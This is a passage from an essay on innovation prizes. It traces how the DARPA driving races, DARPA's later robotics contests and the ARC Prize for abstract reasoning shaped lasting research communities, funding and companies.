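No robot in the desert had to deal with another moving vehicle. When Stanley caught up with H1ghlander, one of Carnegie Mellon's two entries, the organisers paused H1ghlander so that Stanley could pass. In the Urban Challenge, which DARPA held at a closed air force base in Victorville, California, in November 2007, 11 robots shared the streets with about 30 cars driven by people. The robots had to merge, park, take turns at junctions and obey California's traffic rules.

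The cars could now sense their surroundings much better. In the earlier races, each laser had scanned a single line. A new lidar, or laser distance sensor, from a company called Velodyne spun 64 lasers and took over a million measurements a second. Both Boss and Stanford's new car, Junior, carried one. The sensor's inventor, David Hall, ran a loudspeaker business and had entered the desert races as Team Digital Auto Drive, which got six miles in 2004 and 26 in 2005. He then stopped competing and sold his sensor to the other teams.

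A driver in traffic also has to predict what others will do. Junior found moving cars by comparing successive laser scans. If a spot was empty in one scan and occupied in the next, something had probably moved there, and the software tracked it from then on.

*Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes how Boss divided its planning into three layers. The first chose the quickest route, allowing for blocked roads. The second applied the rules of the road. At a junction, for example, it worked out which vehicle had arrived first and waited for a gap long enough for Boss to cross. The third generated possible paths for the next few moments and scored them for smoothness and for distance from obstacles and from the centre of the lane. Boss followed the path with the best score, then repeated the process.

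Boss almost failed to start because a giant video screen for spectators was interfering with its satellite positioning. The organisers switched the screen off, and Boss went on to finish first, with Junior crossing the line 19 minutes later, according to DARPA. Virginia Tech took third place.

The robots showed that they could drive in traffic for an afternoon, but none of the races included the roadworks and new road layouts that human drivers regularly meet. Thrun wrote afterwards that the systems were "still far too unreliable for practical use".

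### How DARPA paid for the races and kept them going

DARPA announced a second race one day after the first failed, according to its ten-year review of the races (DARPA, 2014). That gave the teams a reason to keep their vehicles and volunteers. Within three weeks, before DARPA had published a date, more than 200 people wrote to ask about the next race. The Ansari XPRIZE, which ended the same year as the first race, gave its losing teams nothing further to aim for.

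The agency also made the task harder each time and changed who paid for the work. In 2004 teams could not use any federal money, and in 2005 they could not charge their costs to a government contract. For 2007 teams could either enter at their own expense or propose a development project and receive up to $1 million in exchange for giving the government limited rights to use the technology (DARPA press release, 2006). DARPA chose 11 teams to fund from more than 60 proposals, according to socalTECH's *DARPA Selects Urban Challenge Participants* (2006). Five of the six vehicles that finished came from those 11 teams.

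According to *Eleven Teams Receive Track A Grants, Prize Authority Revoked*, a post by Princeton University's team, PAVE, Congress voted in 2006 not to extend DARPA's power to award prizes, so the winners would get trophies instead of cash. The unfunded teams had until 13 October to apply. A month after that deadline, Shuldiner (2006) reported in *DARPA Readies New Robot-Vehicle Challenge* that 78 of them had applied and that there would be no cash prize. Kash (2007), in *R&D, DARPA style*, credits defence officials with finding a way to restore the prize money by August 2007.

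This comes close to an experiment on how much the purse matters. The purse (V in the entrant's calculation) had fallen to zero, yet 78 teams without DARPA funding still applied to build a robot car. Some may have applied before they heard the news, or guessed that the money would return, and applying takes little effort. The total field was also less than half the size of the 2005 one, though the task was much harder and probably more expensive. Still, it seems unlikely that most of these teams were competing for the money. Even in 2005, when the purse was certain, the 43 semi-finalist teams had more than 1,000 members in total, so the prize came to less than $2,000 per person for a year or more of spare-time work.

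Nor was the purse DARPA's main expense. Tweney, in *Eyes on the Prize*, gives the agency's estimate that the Grand Challenge cost it $22 million, including the $2 million prize, so the prize was about 9 percent of the bill. For the 2007 race, New Equipment Digest (2017) gives a total budget of about $30 million. Assuming that this covers everything, it divides roughly as follows:

cash prizes = $3.5 million

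development money = up to 11 × $1 million = $11 million

everything else = about $15.5 million

By the last race, DARPA was spending up to three times as much on push funding as on prizes. This weakens the driving races as evidence that prizes work better than grants, because the contest that led most directly to an industry was largely a grant programme.

DARPA also required every semi-finalist in 2005 to write a technical paper, and it published the papers so that other teams and outside researchers could use them. During qualifying, the agency noticed a good deal of technical exchange in the garages. After 2007 the *Journal of Field Robotics* published special issues on the Urban Challenge entries. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, by Campbell, How and Murray, who had all taken part, compared different teams' methods and set out the long-term research problems that remained,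 which gave graduate students who had not been at the event a place to start. This openness fits Sigurdson's finding that scientists who took part in the 2005 race collaborated more widely afterwards.

### From Victorville to Google

Larry Page, one of Google's founders, flew in to watch the 2007 race. He already knew Thrun, who was working on Google's Street View. Thrun also lists Google among his team's sponsors. In 2009 Page asked Thrun to start a self-driving car project at Google. According to New Equipment Digest, Thrun's first five hires were all veterans of the Urban Challenge: Urmson, Mike Montemerlo, Dmitri Dolgov, Dirk Haehnel and Anthony Levandowski.

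Following only the winners would miss people like Levandowski, whom Google recruited despite his team's poor results. He had led a team from Berkeley that built a self-balancing motorcycle, which was withdrawn before the start in 2004 and did not get past the qualifying round in 2005.

The new project continued the work of the races, with many of the same people. Its cars used detailed maps, lidar and learned predictions of what other road users would do. By 2014 they had driven more than 700,000 miles on public roads, and in 2016 the project became a separate company, Waymo.

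The 14 months or so between the Urban Challenge and the start of Google's project offer some clues about how much of what followed depended on Google's money. DARPA did not hold a fourth driving race. The car industry cut its research spending during the recession, and General Motors, the main sponsor of Boss, filed for bankruptcy in 2009. Teams still had work, but most of the recorded work was military or industrial. Torc, a small Virginia company that had built the third-placed car with Virginia Tech, says it began working for the Department of Defense immediately after the race and later worked with the machinery maker Caterpillar. Oshkosh, which had entered TerraMax, continued developing unmanned trucks for the Marine Corps.

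Without Google, the field would probably have survived on a smaller scale, selling to the military and mining companies while carmakers gradually added driver aids. Much the same happened after 1997, when researchers had also just given a successful demonstration, and this is the best evidence that Google's decision mattered a great deal. It isn't conclusive, because the field had better sensors and far more people in 2007 than in 1997, and someone else might have come forward after the recession.

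Larry Burns, who headed research at General Motors during the 2007 race, told New Equipment Digest that car company chiefs had expected the technology to arrive in about 2030 to 2040. He thinks Google's founders "pulled this industry forward by at least a decade". Burns was consulting for Waymo at the time, which is a reason for caution, but he was also admitting that his own former industry had been too timid.

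Google probably would not have started when it did without the races. Anthony Tether, who ran DARPA at the time, says that Google provided the money once the Urban Challenge had shown that autonomous driving was feasible. He has an obvious interest in crediting DARPA, but the list of people Google hired supports his account. Google might have found Thrun anyway, since he was already a well-known roboticist. Without the races, it would have had much more trouble finding a dozen younger engineers who had made a car drive itself through traffic, because hardly any existed before 2007.

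### The companies that followed

Engineers from the races soon left Google and the universities to start or join other companies.

| Company | Link to the races | What happened | Who paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | Google's project, under Thrun | Leading robotaxi operator in 2025 | Google's parent company, later other investors too |
| Aurora | Co-founded by Urmson | Began running driverless trucks in Texas in 2025 | Investors |
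| Argo AI | Co-founded by Bryan Salesky, software lead for Boss | Closed in 2022 | Ford and Volkswagen |
| Zoox | Co-founded by Jesse Levinson of the Stanford team | Amazon bought it in 2020 | Investors, then Amazon |
| Otto | Co-founded by Levandowski | Uber bought it in 2016 and gave up on trucks in 2018 | Uber |
| Torc | Built the third-placed car in 2007 with Virginia Tech | Moved from military and mining vehicles to long-haul trucks | Department of Defense, Caterpillar, then Daimler |
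| May Mobility | Founded by Edwin Olson of the MIT team | Running shuttles and robotaxis in 2025 | Investors and transit customers |

The closures show how much these companies depend on a few rich backers. Ford had promised Argo AI up to $1 billion, but the company shut within months of Ford and Volkswagen deciding to stop funding it. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition.

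The people have stayed in the field longer than the companies have lasted. Ford hired several hundred of Argo's engineers to develop driver aids, and Salesky started another company in 2023 to develop self-driving trucks. In 2017, ten years after the last race, Waymo alone still employed at least eight people who had taken part in the challenges.

Newcomers have long outnumbered veterans of the Challenges. By 2017 more than 40 companies had permits to test autonomous vehicles in California. When the Boss team held its tenth reunion that October, one visitor was a 27-year-old Aurora engineer who had been about 17 during the race.

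Shared resources survived too, though mostly in universities. Researchers in Karlsruhe, whose car AnnieWAY had been a finalist in 2007, used it to record KITTI, a collection of street scenes that they released publicly in 2012. KITTI became one of the standard tests for software that recognises cars and pedestrians. The companies have been much more secretive. In 2017 Waymo sued Uber, alleging that Uber had stolen trade secrets through its purchase of Otto, and veterans who had swapped advice at the desert races found themselves on opposite sides. The two companies settled the following year.

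The races left both a research community and an industry, and the field passes all four tests. It has been slower to produce a service that people can use. In May 2025, more than 17 years after Victorville, fully driverless cars were running on a limited basis, largely in parts of California, Arizona and Texas, according to Tech Brew's *Our self-driving future has yet to materialize. What's next for AV tech?* They were spreading to new areas quickly, and Waymo was well ahead of its competitors. Olson, who helped build MIT's car in 2007, said of the technology, "It can't do everything. But it works pretty damn well". Several of the companies in the table would have disappeared if their backers had insisted on a profit sooner.

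Congress wanted a third of ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, but the military came nowhere near that. A sponsor that judged the races only by this original goal would call them a failure.

### The Robotics Challenge and the Subterranean Challenge

DARPA has repeated the format many times since, including in its AI Cyber Challenge for software security. Two of its later robotics contests are useful comparisons because they had a similar design but did not lead to an industry on the same scale.

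The DARPA Robotics Challenge ran from 2012 to 2015 and was for robots that could help after a disaster, such as the one at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011. As with the driving races, DARPA held several rounds, funded some of the teams and made the tasks harder when the robots did well. It also lent Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics, to the teams that did best in a simulated contest, and paid for work on Gazebo, the free simulation software they used. The tasks in the final included driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting through a wall and climbing stairs. Many of the robots fell over, and a team from the South Korean university KAIST won the $2 million first prize with a robot that took nearly 45 minutes.

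Google invested in this field too. In 2013 it bought Boston Dynamics and Schaft, a Japanese company whose robot won the trials that December. Schaft then withdrew from the final to work on a product. But Google had no clear use for humanoid robots, and no other customers were waiting to buy them. Its parent company sold Boston Dynamics in 2017 and closed Schaft the next year. The driving project had survived years without revenue because Google's founders believed in an enormous market for it. Google could also afford to keep funding walking robots, but it gave up on them after about four years.

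Many of the researchers nevertheless kept working on the problem in universities and institutes. Jerry Pratt, who led the second-placed team in 2015, stayed at its base, a non-profit institute in Florida, until 2022. He then became chief technology officer of Figure, a start-up that makes humanoid robots, and has since co-founded another. By the time he joined Figure, advances in AI had persuaded investors that such robots might soon do useful work. Figure, like Tesla, had never competed. The contest probably helped keep a group of skilled people together until the investment arrived, but it did little to attract that investment.

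In the Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, teams used groups of walking, wheeled and flying robots to search tunnels, underground stations and caves for objects such as backpacks and phones. They scored a point for each object whose position they reported to within five metres. Radio signals barely travel underground, so the robots had to map their surroundings and make most decisions themselves. DARPA again funded some of the teams, and held preliminary rounds in different settings before the final in a Kentucky cavern. An international team called CERBERUS won the $2 million first prize on a tie-break, ahead of a team from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

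No company the size of Google hired the finalists as a group, and there has been no rush of investment like the one in cars. But mines, power stations and chemical plants will pay for robots that can inspect places where it is dangerous or expensive to send people. ANYbotics, which made the walking robots that CERBERUS used, sells them for industrial inspection, and Emesent, which was part of the CSIRO team, sells a mapping device for mines. Ali Agha, who led the team from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, later founded Field AI, which writes software for robots on construction and industrial sites and had raised several hundred million dollars by 2025.

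Field AI may owe a good deal to the contest, since its founder spent three years working on the same kind of software for it. The case is weaker for ANYbotics, which dates from 2016, and Emesent, which spun out of CSIRO in 2018, before the first underground round. Both were already aiming at industrial customers, so the contest more likely improved their robots than created their businesses.

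## The ARC Prize for abstract reasoning

The ARC Prize is a yearly contest for software that solves abstract puzzles. Entrants need only code, whereas those in DARPA's contests usually needed a vehicle or a robot. More than 1,400 teams entered in each of its first two years. The organisers want to speed up public progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. They have no connection with the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation.

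Like the driving races, the ARC Prize is held again with a harder task as entrants improve. But its entrants also have to compete with AI companies outside the contest that are working on the same puzzles with far more computing power.

### The puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids, typically three. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented example, much easier than most real ones, in which each digit stands for a colour and 0 for an empty square:

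```
           Input      Output
Pair 1     4 0 0      0 0 4
           0 0 0      0 0 0
           0 0 0      0 0 0

Pair 2     0 7 0      0 7 0
           0 0 0      0 0 0
           7 0 0      0 0 7

Test       2 2 0        ?
           0 0 0
           0 3 3
```

The first pair fits several rules. The coloured square may have slid to the right-hand edge, or the whole grid may have turned 90 degrees clockwise or flipped from left to right. In the second pair, the upper 7 stays in place, which rules out sliding and turning but fits a flip. The answer's top row is therefore 0 2 2 and its bottom row is 3 3 0.

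Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of the field (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), describes a puzzle in which red line segments act as axes and the solver has to draw cyan diamonds symmetrically around them. A solver gets two attempts at each puzzle, and a single wrong square makes an answer wrong.

Chollet thought that software could pass most AI tests of the time by training on enough similar material, without being able to handle anything new. He proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each ARC puzzle therefore has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't help with the next, and it gives only a few example pairs, too few for ordinary statistical learning. The puzzles need no language or specialist knowledge, only ideas that children typically have by the age of four, such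 as objects, counting and simple geometry. Of the 1,000 puzzles, 100 are secret and used to score the contests.

Large language models, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT, did poorly on the test for several years. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored zero on a public set of the puzzles. People do much better. Two people who tried the secret puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent, but in a New York University study that Vahdati and colleagues cite, the average online worker solved 77 percent of a public set.

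### The contests from 2020 to 2026

Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, held the first contest in 2020 with $20,000 in prizes. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 913 teams entered, and the winner solved about 20 percent of the secret puzzles. The winning program had a library of simple grid operations and tried combinations of them until one fitted. Lab42, a non-profit laboratory in Davos, held two more contests in 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes. By the end of 2023 the best score was 33 percent.

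In June 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize with more than $1 million in prize money. That was at least 50 times as much as in 2020, but the number of teams rose by only 57 percent, and growing interest in AI probably explains some of the increase.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| Grand prize, for a score of 85% | $600,000 (unclaimed) | $700,000 (unclaimed) |
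| Computing power per entry | About $10 worth | About $50 worth |
| Teams | 1,430 | 1,455 |
| Papers | 47 | 90 |
| Best score | 55.5% | 24.0% |

In 2024 the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 percent in five months, after rising by only 13 points between the 2020 and 2023 contests. But Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) point out in *ARC Prize 2024* that the 2020 entries together solved 49 percent of the secret puzzles, so somebody could have reached that score in 2020 by combining them. The MindsAI team achieved both the 33 and 55.5 percent scores, and it had been working on the puzzles before the prize money increased. The larger prize more plausibly explains why several other teams caught up so quickly than why the best score rose.

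The 24 percent in 2025 was on harder puzzles, so it does not show that entrants got worse. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids, but its puzzles often require several steps in sequence or a rule that changes with the context. People take about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The organisers tested the new puzzles on more than 400 members of the public and kept only the puzzles that at least two people could solve.

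In 2026 the foundation introduced ARC-AGI-3, which consists of simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares, has up to seven controls and receives no instructions, so it must discover both what the controls do and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a fairly good human playing for the first time:

level score = (human's actions ÷ player's actions)²

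If the human needs 10 actions and an AI system needs 20, the system scores 25 percent for that level. If it needs 100, it scores 1 percent. Squaring the ratio of human to AI actions makes it hard to score well by trying everything. Later levels count for more than early ones, which a player can sometimes pass by luck.

The 2026 purse was $2 million, spread over ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and papers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* allots $850,000 to the ARC-AGI-3 track. Of this, $700,000 is for the first entry to score 100 percent and carries over to the next contest if nobody does. The five best entries share $75,000 whatever they score. The remaining $75,000 funds two milestone prizes, on 30 June and 30 September, for the best entries with published code by each date. Earlier contests paid out only at the end, so teams had little reason to share their work while rivals could still use it.

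Because 2026 was to be ARC-AGI-2's final year, the organisers also guaranteed its grand prize to the best team. This changed it from a first-to-achieve prize to a best-in-class one, in Kay's terms, presumably because the organisers would rather reward the best public solution than retire the puzzles with the prize unclaimed. Teams had until 2 November to submit, and ARC Prize scheduled the results for 4 December 2026.

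### How the organisers tried to build a community

The purse is a poor explanation for why most teams take part. The prizes that the organisers awarded came to $137,500 in both 2024 and 2025, which works out as follows:

2024: $137,500 ÷ 1,430 teams ≈ $96 per team

2025: $137,500 ÷ 1,455 teams ≈ $95 per team

The foundation pays members of the public more than that, $115 to $140, to try its games for 90 minutes. Teams could also hope for the grand prize, but none came within 29 points of the score it required in either year. Most teams must therefore have entered for other reasons, such as interest in the problem, practice or a reputation on Kaggle.

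Prizewinners have to publish their code under a licence that lets anyone use it. Chollet and colleagues introduced this rule because companies no longer publish most of their best AI research. In 2024, MindsAI gave up the $25,000 first prize to keep its code private. Since 2025, according to ARC Prize, teams have had to publish before they see their final score, so they can no longer wait to find out how valuable their method is. MindsAI published its 2025 entry and took third place. This is encouraging, although MindsAI also had less to protect because the entry scored only 12.6 percent.

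In 2025 the main paper prizes came to $75,000 and the score prizes to $50,000. The judges mark each paper on six equally weighted criteria: its entry's score, how widely the method applies, how much it helps others towards the 85 percent target, how well the paper explains why the method works, how complete the paper is and how new the idea is. A low-scoring entry with a good idea can therefore win a prize. The third-place paper in 2025 described a method that scored about 4 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

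The limits on computing power keep the contest open to people without rich backers. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), an entry in the 2025 contest had 12 hours to solve 240 puzzles on four graphics processors, with no internet connection. It therefore could not use a commercial model such as ChatGPT, and a large company could not win just by renting more machines.

The organisers replace a benchmark when its scores stop meaning much. By the end of 2024, four contests had used the same 100 secret puzzles, and the organisers had given entrants about 10,000 scores on them. A team can learn a little about the answers from each score by changing its software and seeing whether the score rises.

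All this work takes permanent staff. In January 2025 the organisers announced a non-profit foundation, which also raises donations, checks the scores of commercial models and employs its own game designers. It has also hired outside researchers to write software for ARC-AGI-3. The Board of Longitude similarly began by judging entries and later paid for research, though that change took decades.

### Test-time training, refinement loops and a very small model

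Two methods spread through the contest. The first, test-time training, changes when a model learns. An ordinary language model stops learning before anyone uses it, but with test-time training it learns from each new puzzle as well:

1. Before the contest, the team trains a model on a large number of puzzles in the ARC style, many of them generated by computer.
2. When a new puzzle arrives, the software turns its few pairs into many, for example by rotating the grids or swapping the colours.
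3. It briefly retrains the model on those pairs, which adjusts the model to this puzzle's rule.
4. The adjusted model predicts the missing grid.
5. The software goes back to the original model for the next puzzle.

In 2024 the best language model that predicted grids without test-time training scored 11 percent. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of MindsAI had begun using test-time training on ARC puzzles in 2023. They didn't publish their 2024 version, but their scores inspired other teams to write their own versions. One of those teams, the ARChitects, scored 53.5 percent, won the contest and published its code. In 2025 NVARC, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, built on that code and beat the ARChitects by 24 percent to 16.5. The organisers had intended the open-source rule to let rivals build on a previous winner's method in this way.

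A refinement loop makes an attempt, checks it and uses the errors to improve it. For an ARC puzzle, a language model can write a short program to turn the first grid of each example pair into the second. The software runs the program on the pairs and sends any errors back to the model, which revises the program. Once a program gets every pair right, the software applies it to the test grid. Ryan Greenblatt used an early form of this method in 2024, when he had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of programs for each puzzle and repair the most promising. In 2025 Jeremy Berman's software used a similar loop with rules in plain English instead of programs.

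Refinement can be expensive. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) checked a refinement loop that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The loop raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 percent, but it also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Refinement also needs a reliable way to check each attempt. ARC puzzles have example pairs for this, but many problems outside the contest have no equivalent.

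The best paper of 2025 used refinement inside a very small neural network. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One of the prizewinning papers of 2024 had used a model with 8 billion, more than a thousand times as many. The small model works with the puzzle (x), its current answer (y) and some working notes (z), which are lists of numbers rather than words:

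1. It starts with the puzzle and an initial answer.
2. It updates the notes several times, using the puzzle, the answer and the existing notes: z = f(x, y, z).
3. It revises the answer, using the notes: y = f(y, z).
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 16 times.

The same small network, *f*, does all of this, so adding rounds does not require a larger model. Later rounds can also correct earlier mistakes. The model solved 45 percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent in ARC-AGI-2. According to ARC Prize (2025), NVARC's winning entry included components based on it.

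### Who came back

Four of the five teams that won score prizes in 2025 had also done well in 2024:

| Winner in 2025 | Result in 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| NVARC | One member, Jean-François Puget, won a paper award |
| The ARChitects | First place |
| MindsAI | Highest score, but ineligible |
| Lonnie | Not among the winners |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | Second place |

Of the six teams with the best scores in 2024, three were among the winners a year later. The other three may have entered again and placed lower. The organisers singled out 16 papers in 2025. At least four had an author whose name also appears in the 2024 results (ARC Prize, 2024), but none of the top three did. The contest seems to have kept some of its best entrants while staying open to newcomers.

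These counts probably overstate how many people stay, since winners have more reason than most to return. They also cover only one year. A few people have stayed longer. Cole and Osman have worked on the puzzles since at least 2023, and Simon Ouellette, who won a paper award in 2024, had taken part in the Lab42 contests. They were already committed when the prizes were modest, so a million-dollar purse can't have attracted them.

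Companies also took up the puzzles, which surprised the organisers. By the end of 2024 they knew of at least seven organisations with more than $1 million in funding that were trying to solve ARC, including Basis, Tufa Labs, Agemo and Symbolica. At least two of these carried on when the task changed from puzzles to games. Tufa Labs won a small preview contest for ARC-AGI-3 in August 2025 and then the first milestone prize in 2026. Symbolica wrote and publicly released software for playing the games.

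Most of these people do not depend on the prize for a living. NVIDIA's researchers have salaries, start-ups have investors, and many of the people who wrote papers work at universities. A good ARC score helps a start-up show investors what it can do, which is part of *b* in the entrant's calculation. But this advertising only works while people pay attention to the benchmark, and the foundation does a lot to keep it in the news. So far, people working on ARC have always had another contest ahead.

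Research by people who never competed is better evidence of a lasting community than the growth from 47 papers to 90, because the 2025 rules required every paper to describe a working entry. The New York University study measured human performance and was not an attempt to win. Vahdati and colleagues, who are not among the winners, reviewed 82 approaches to the puzzles and plan to keep their survey up to date. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) uses the puzzles and games to examine how AI systems adapt their reasoning, without treating a high score as the goal. Such researchers could continue if the foundation stopped awarding prizes, because the public puzzles and published code would still be available.

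But changing the benchmark makes some of that code less useful. According to ARC Prize's descriptions, none of the three entries that won the first milestone prize in 2026 used test-time training. Tufa Labs had won the preview with a small network that learned which actions changed the screen, but its milestone entry had a language model write and run Python code. The foundation reduced the effect by publishing templates, and the teams in second and third place both started from one. Still, a community accumulates less if it has to learn a new task every year or two.

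### What frontier labs left for the entrants

OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model on 20 December 2024, two weeks after the organisers had named that year's winners. It cost about $4,500 a puzzle. In 2025 four frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI) published ARC scores for their new models. Those models now do far better than the contest entries, though at a much higher price:

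| | Best contest score | Frontier score outside the contest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 55.5%, about $0.10 a puzzle | Over 96%, $7.17 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24%, $0.20 a puzzle | 84.6%, $13.62 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Results due in December 2026 | 99.9%, about $340 a game |

The contest scores are from 2024 and 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached both of the higher puzzle scores by February 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the higher game score that September. The comparison is rough because the contest and the frontier labs used different sets of secret puzzles.

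Each version has lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 was a hard test for about five years. On ARC-AGI-2, a commercial model came within half a point of the 85 percent target after 11 months. By March 2026, The Decoder described both as effectively saturated. When ARC-AGI-3 opened that month, no frontier model scored above 0.5 percent, but it lasted just over five months.

Part of the change came from how the organisers ran the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the company's models did much better with software that preserved their earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. With this software, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent with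 the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that worked more like OpenAI's. Even the lower score is more than 100 times the best score in March.

With two months left in the contest, entrants were competing for $700,000 to master games that a commercial model had already mastered. The rules barred them from using that model, and the milestone winners relied on much smaller ones that Alibaba and Google release for free. Tufa Labs reported that most of its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see images of the game, while its hand-designed tools made the results worse. If that holds for other teams, an entrant's score depends heavily on which models large companies release. Jolicoeur-Martineau's model is a counterexample, because it did well on the first set of puzzles without a large company's model.

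Frontier scores may also overstate how well the models handle new problems. When the organisers tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it used the colour code of the ARC puzzles in its reasoning, though they had not given it the code or mentioned ARC. It had evidently been trained on ARC material. Chollet and colleagues think this familiarity helps models solve the puzzles, but they do not know by how much, or whether the companies intended it. A research community needs published puzzles and solutions, but these also give the companies more training material.

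The organisers have two main answers to what is left for entrants, one of which is efficiency. In 2025 they said that reaching 85 percent on the puzzles had become mostly a matter of engineering, while doing it cheaply still required new ideas. NVARC's entry cost about one sixty-eighth as much per puzzle as Gemini 3 Deep Think, although it solved less than a third as many. This cost advantage may not last. Vahdati and colleagues calculate that the price of a high score on ARC-AGI-1 fell 390-fold in a year, largely because newer models make fewer parallel attempts at each puzzle.

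The organisers' other answer, openness, is stronger. They promised to keep holding the contest until somebody beats the benchmark with a solution that anyone can reproduce, and a company's private model doesn't meet that condition. An entrant who matched Astra with a free model on cheap hardware would give other researchers a solution they could reproduce, which OpenAI has not done.

The organisers also expect good ideas to pass from independent researchers to the frontier labs. Their example is step-by-step reasoning by models, which they trace from DeepMind to OpenAI's o1. But DeepMind is itself a frontier lab, so this is weak evidence that contest entrants influence the labs. The organisers also partly credited the prize with a shift in opinion towards new methods in 2024, and cited DeepMind's AlphaProof and o1 as examples of those methods. Both appeared within about three months of the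 prize's launch, too soon for the contest to have prompted them.

On the day of Astra's result, ARC Prize called it a major milestone but repeated that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems. The foundation is now considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves or make open-ended discoveries. Such tests could extend the contest beyond ARC-AGI-3, but its present entrants might not be able to take part. A student with one graphics processor can attempt a grid puzzle, but research on self-improving AI may require computing power that only a large company can afford.

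## Which prize designs go with lasting communities

The ARC Prize is still running, so nobody knows whether its community will outlive it. Older contests offer some guidance if we can tell which of their features mattered. The last column gives the result on the four tests, which cover surviving entrants, their funding, newcomers and shared resources.

| Contest | Rounds | Money during the work | Disclosure | Win condition | Follow-on buyer | Four tests |
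| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longitude rewards, 1714–1828 | Standing offer | Advances and grants | New demand in 1765 | Clear, then changed | Navy, from the 1820s | Passes most; the state kept paying |
| Ansari XPRIZE, 1996–2004 | One | None | Teams kept their designs | Clear | Virgin Galactic, for the winner only | Fails; no losing team left after ten years |
| Lunar Lander Challenge, 2006–09 | Four | None | Teams kept their designs | Clear | NASA, on a small scale at first | Weak; one winner lasted past ten years |
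| Google Lunar XPRIZE, 2007–18 | One, with extensions | $5.25 million for tests | Teams kept their designs | Clear | NASA and investors | Passes three so far; few shared resources |
| Longitude Prize for antibiotics, 2014–24 | One | Small grants to some teams | None known | Changed late | Clinics | Too early |
| XPRIZE for carbon removal, 2021–25 | One | $20 million | None known | Partly up to judges | Companies buying credits | Too early |
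| DARPA driving races, 2004–07 | Three | Up to $1 million each for 11 teams | Technical papers | Clear | Google, from 2009 | Passes all four |
| DARPA Robotics Challenge, 2012–15 | Several | Funding and robots for some teams | Free simulator | Clear | Few until about 2022 | Passes, mainly through universities |
| DARPA Subterranean Challenge, to 2021 | Several | Funding for some teams | None known | Clear | Mines and industrial sites | Promising after five years |
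| ARC Prize, since 2024 | Yearly | Milestone prizes in 2026 | Winners publish their code | Clear, except for papers | Employers and investors | Contest still running |

The table leaves out XPRIZE's genomics contest because XPRIZE cancelled it before anyone competed. The driving races had every feature in the table, so they cannot be used on their own to tell which one mattered. Pairs of contests that differed in one feature but were otherwise alike are more useful for this.

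### Repeated rounds and money along the way

The Ansari XPRIZE and the Lunar Lander Challenge had the same organiser and attracted similar small rocket companies, including Armadillo, which entered both. The Ansari contest ended once a team won, whereas the lander contest ran four times and had second prizes. A much larger share of the lander teams flew something, though their task was also cheaper.

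Ten years after the last award, the difference had shrunk to one company, Masten, which was still building lunar landers. None of the losing Ansari teams was still trying to fly passengers. The extra rounds gave teams time to improve their rockets but did not help them find customers.

Google's lunar contest had only one round, yet two of its entrants were still trying to land on the Moon seven years after the prize expired. Its deadline extensions may have worked like extra rounds, keeping teams together until NASA began buying lunar deliveries in 2018.

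Repeating contests can also discourage people. Hofstetter and colleagues, whose work Kudymowa and colleagues review, ran an online experiment and analysed 260 contests on an innovation platform. They found that people who won nothing in one winner-takes-all contest put less effort into the next one and came up with less innovative ideas.

In a contest held only once, a single prize may work better. *10 Must-Reads on Prizes*, a July 2026 review by Challenge Works, the organisation behind the modern Longitude Prizes, describes an experiment on this. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021) asked 184 people to design software to help small clinics in Mexico share medical equipment, and randomly split them into two groups. One group competed for a single $15,000 prize, and the other for the same sum shared among the ten best proposals. About a third of each group submitted something, and average quality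 was similar. Teams competing for the single prize produced proposals about 25 percent more novel than those competing for shared prizes, but people working alone showed no such difference.

That comparison is based on only about 60 proposals. Still, the two studies suggest that sponsors should divide the prize money differently depending on whether they want one bold answer or want people to return the next year.

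The number of entrants involves a similar choice. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani found in 9,661 software contests that average performance fell as more people competed, but a bigger crowd improved the best entry on problems that drew on several fields of knowledge. An open contest is therefore a good way to solve a hard problem, but it leaves many losing entrants who need some other reason to stay.

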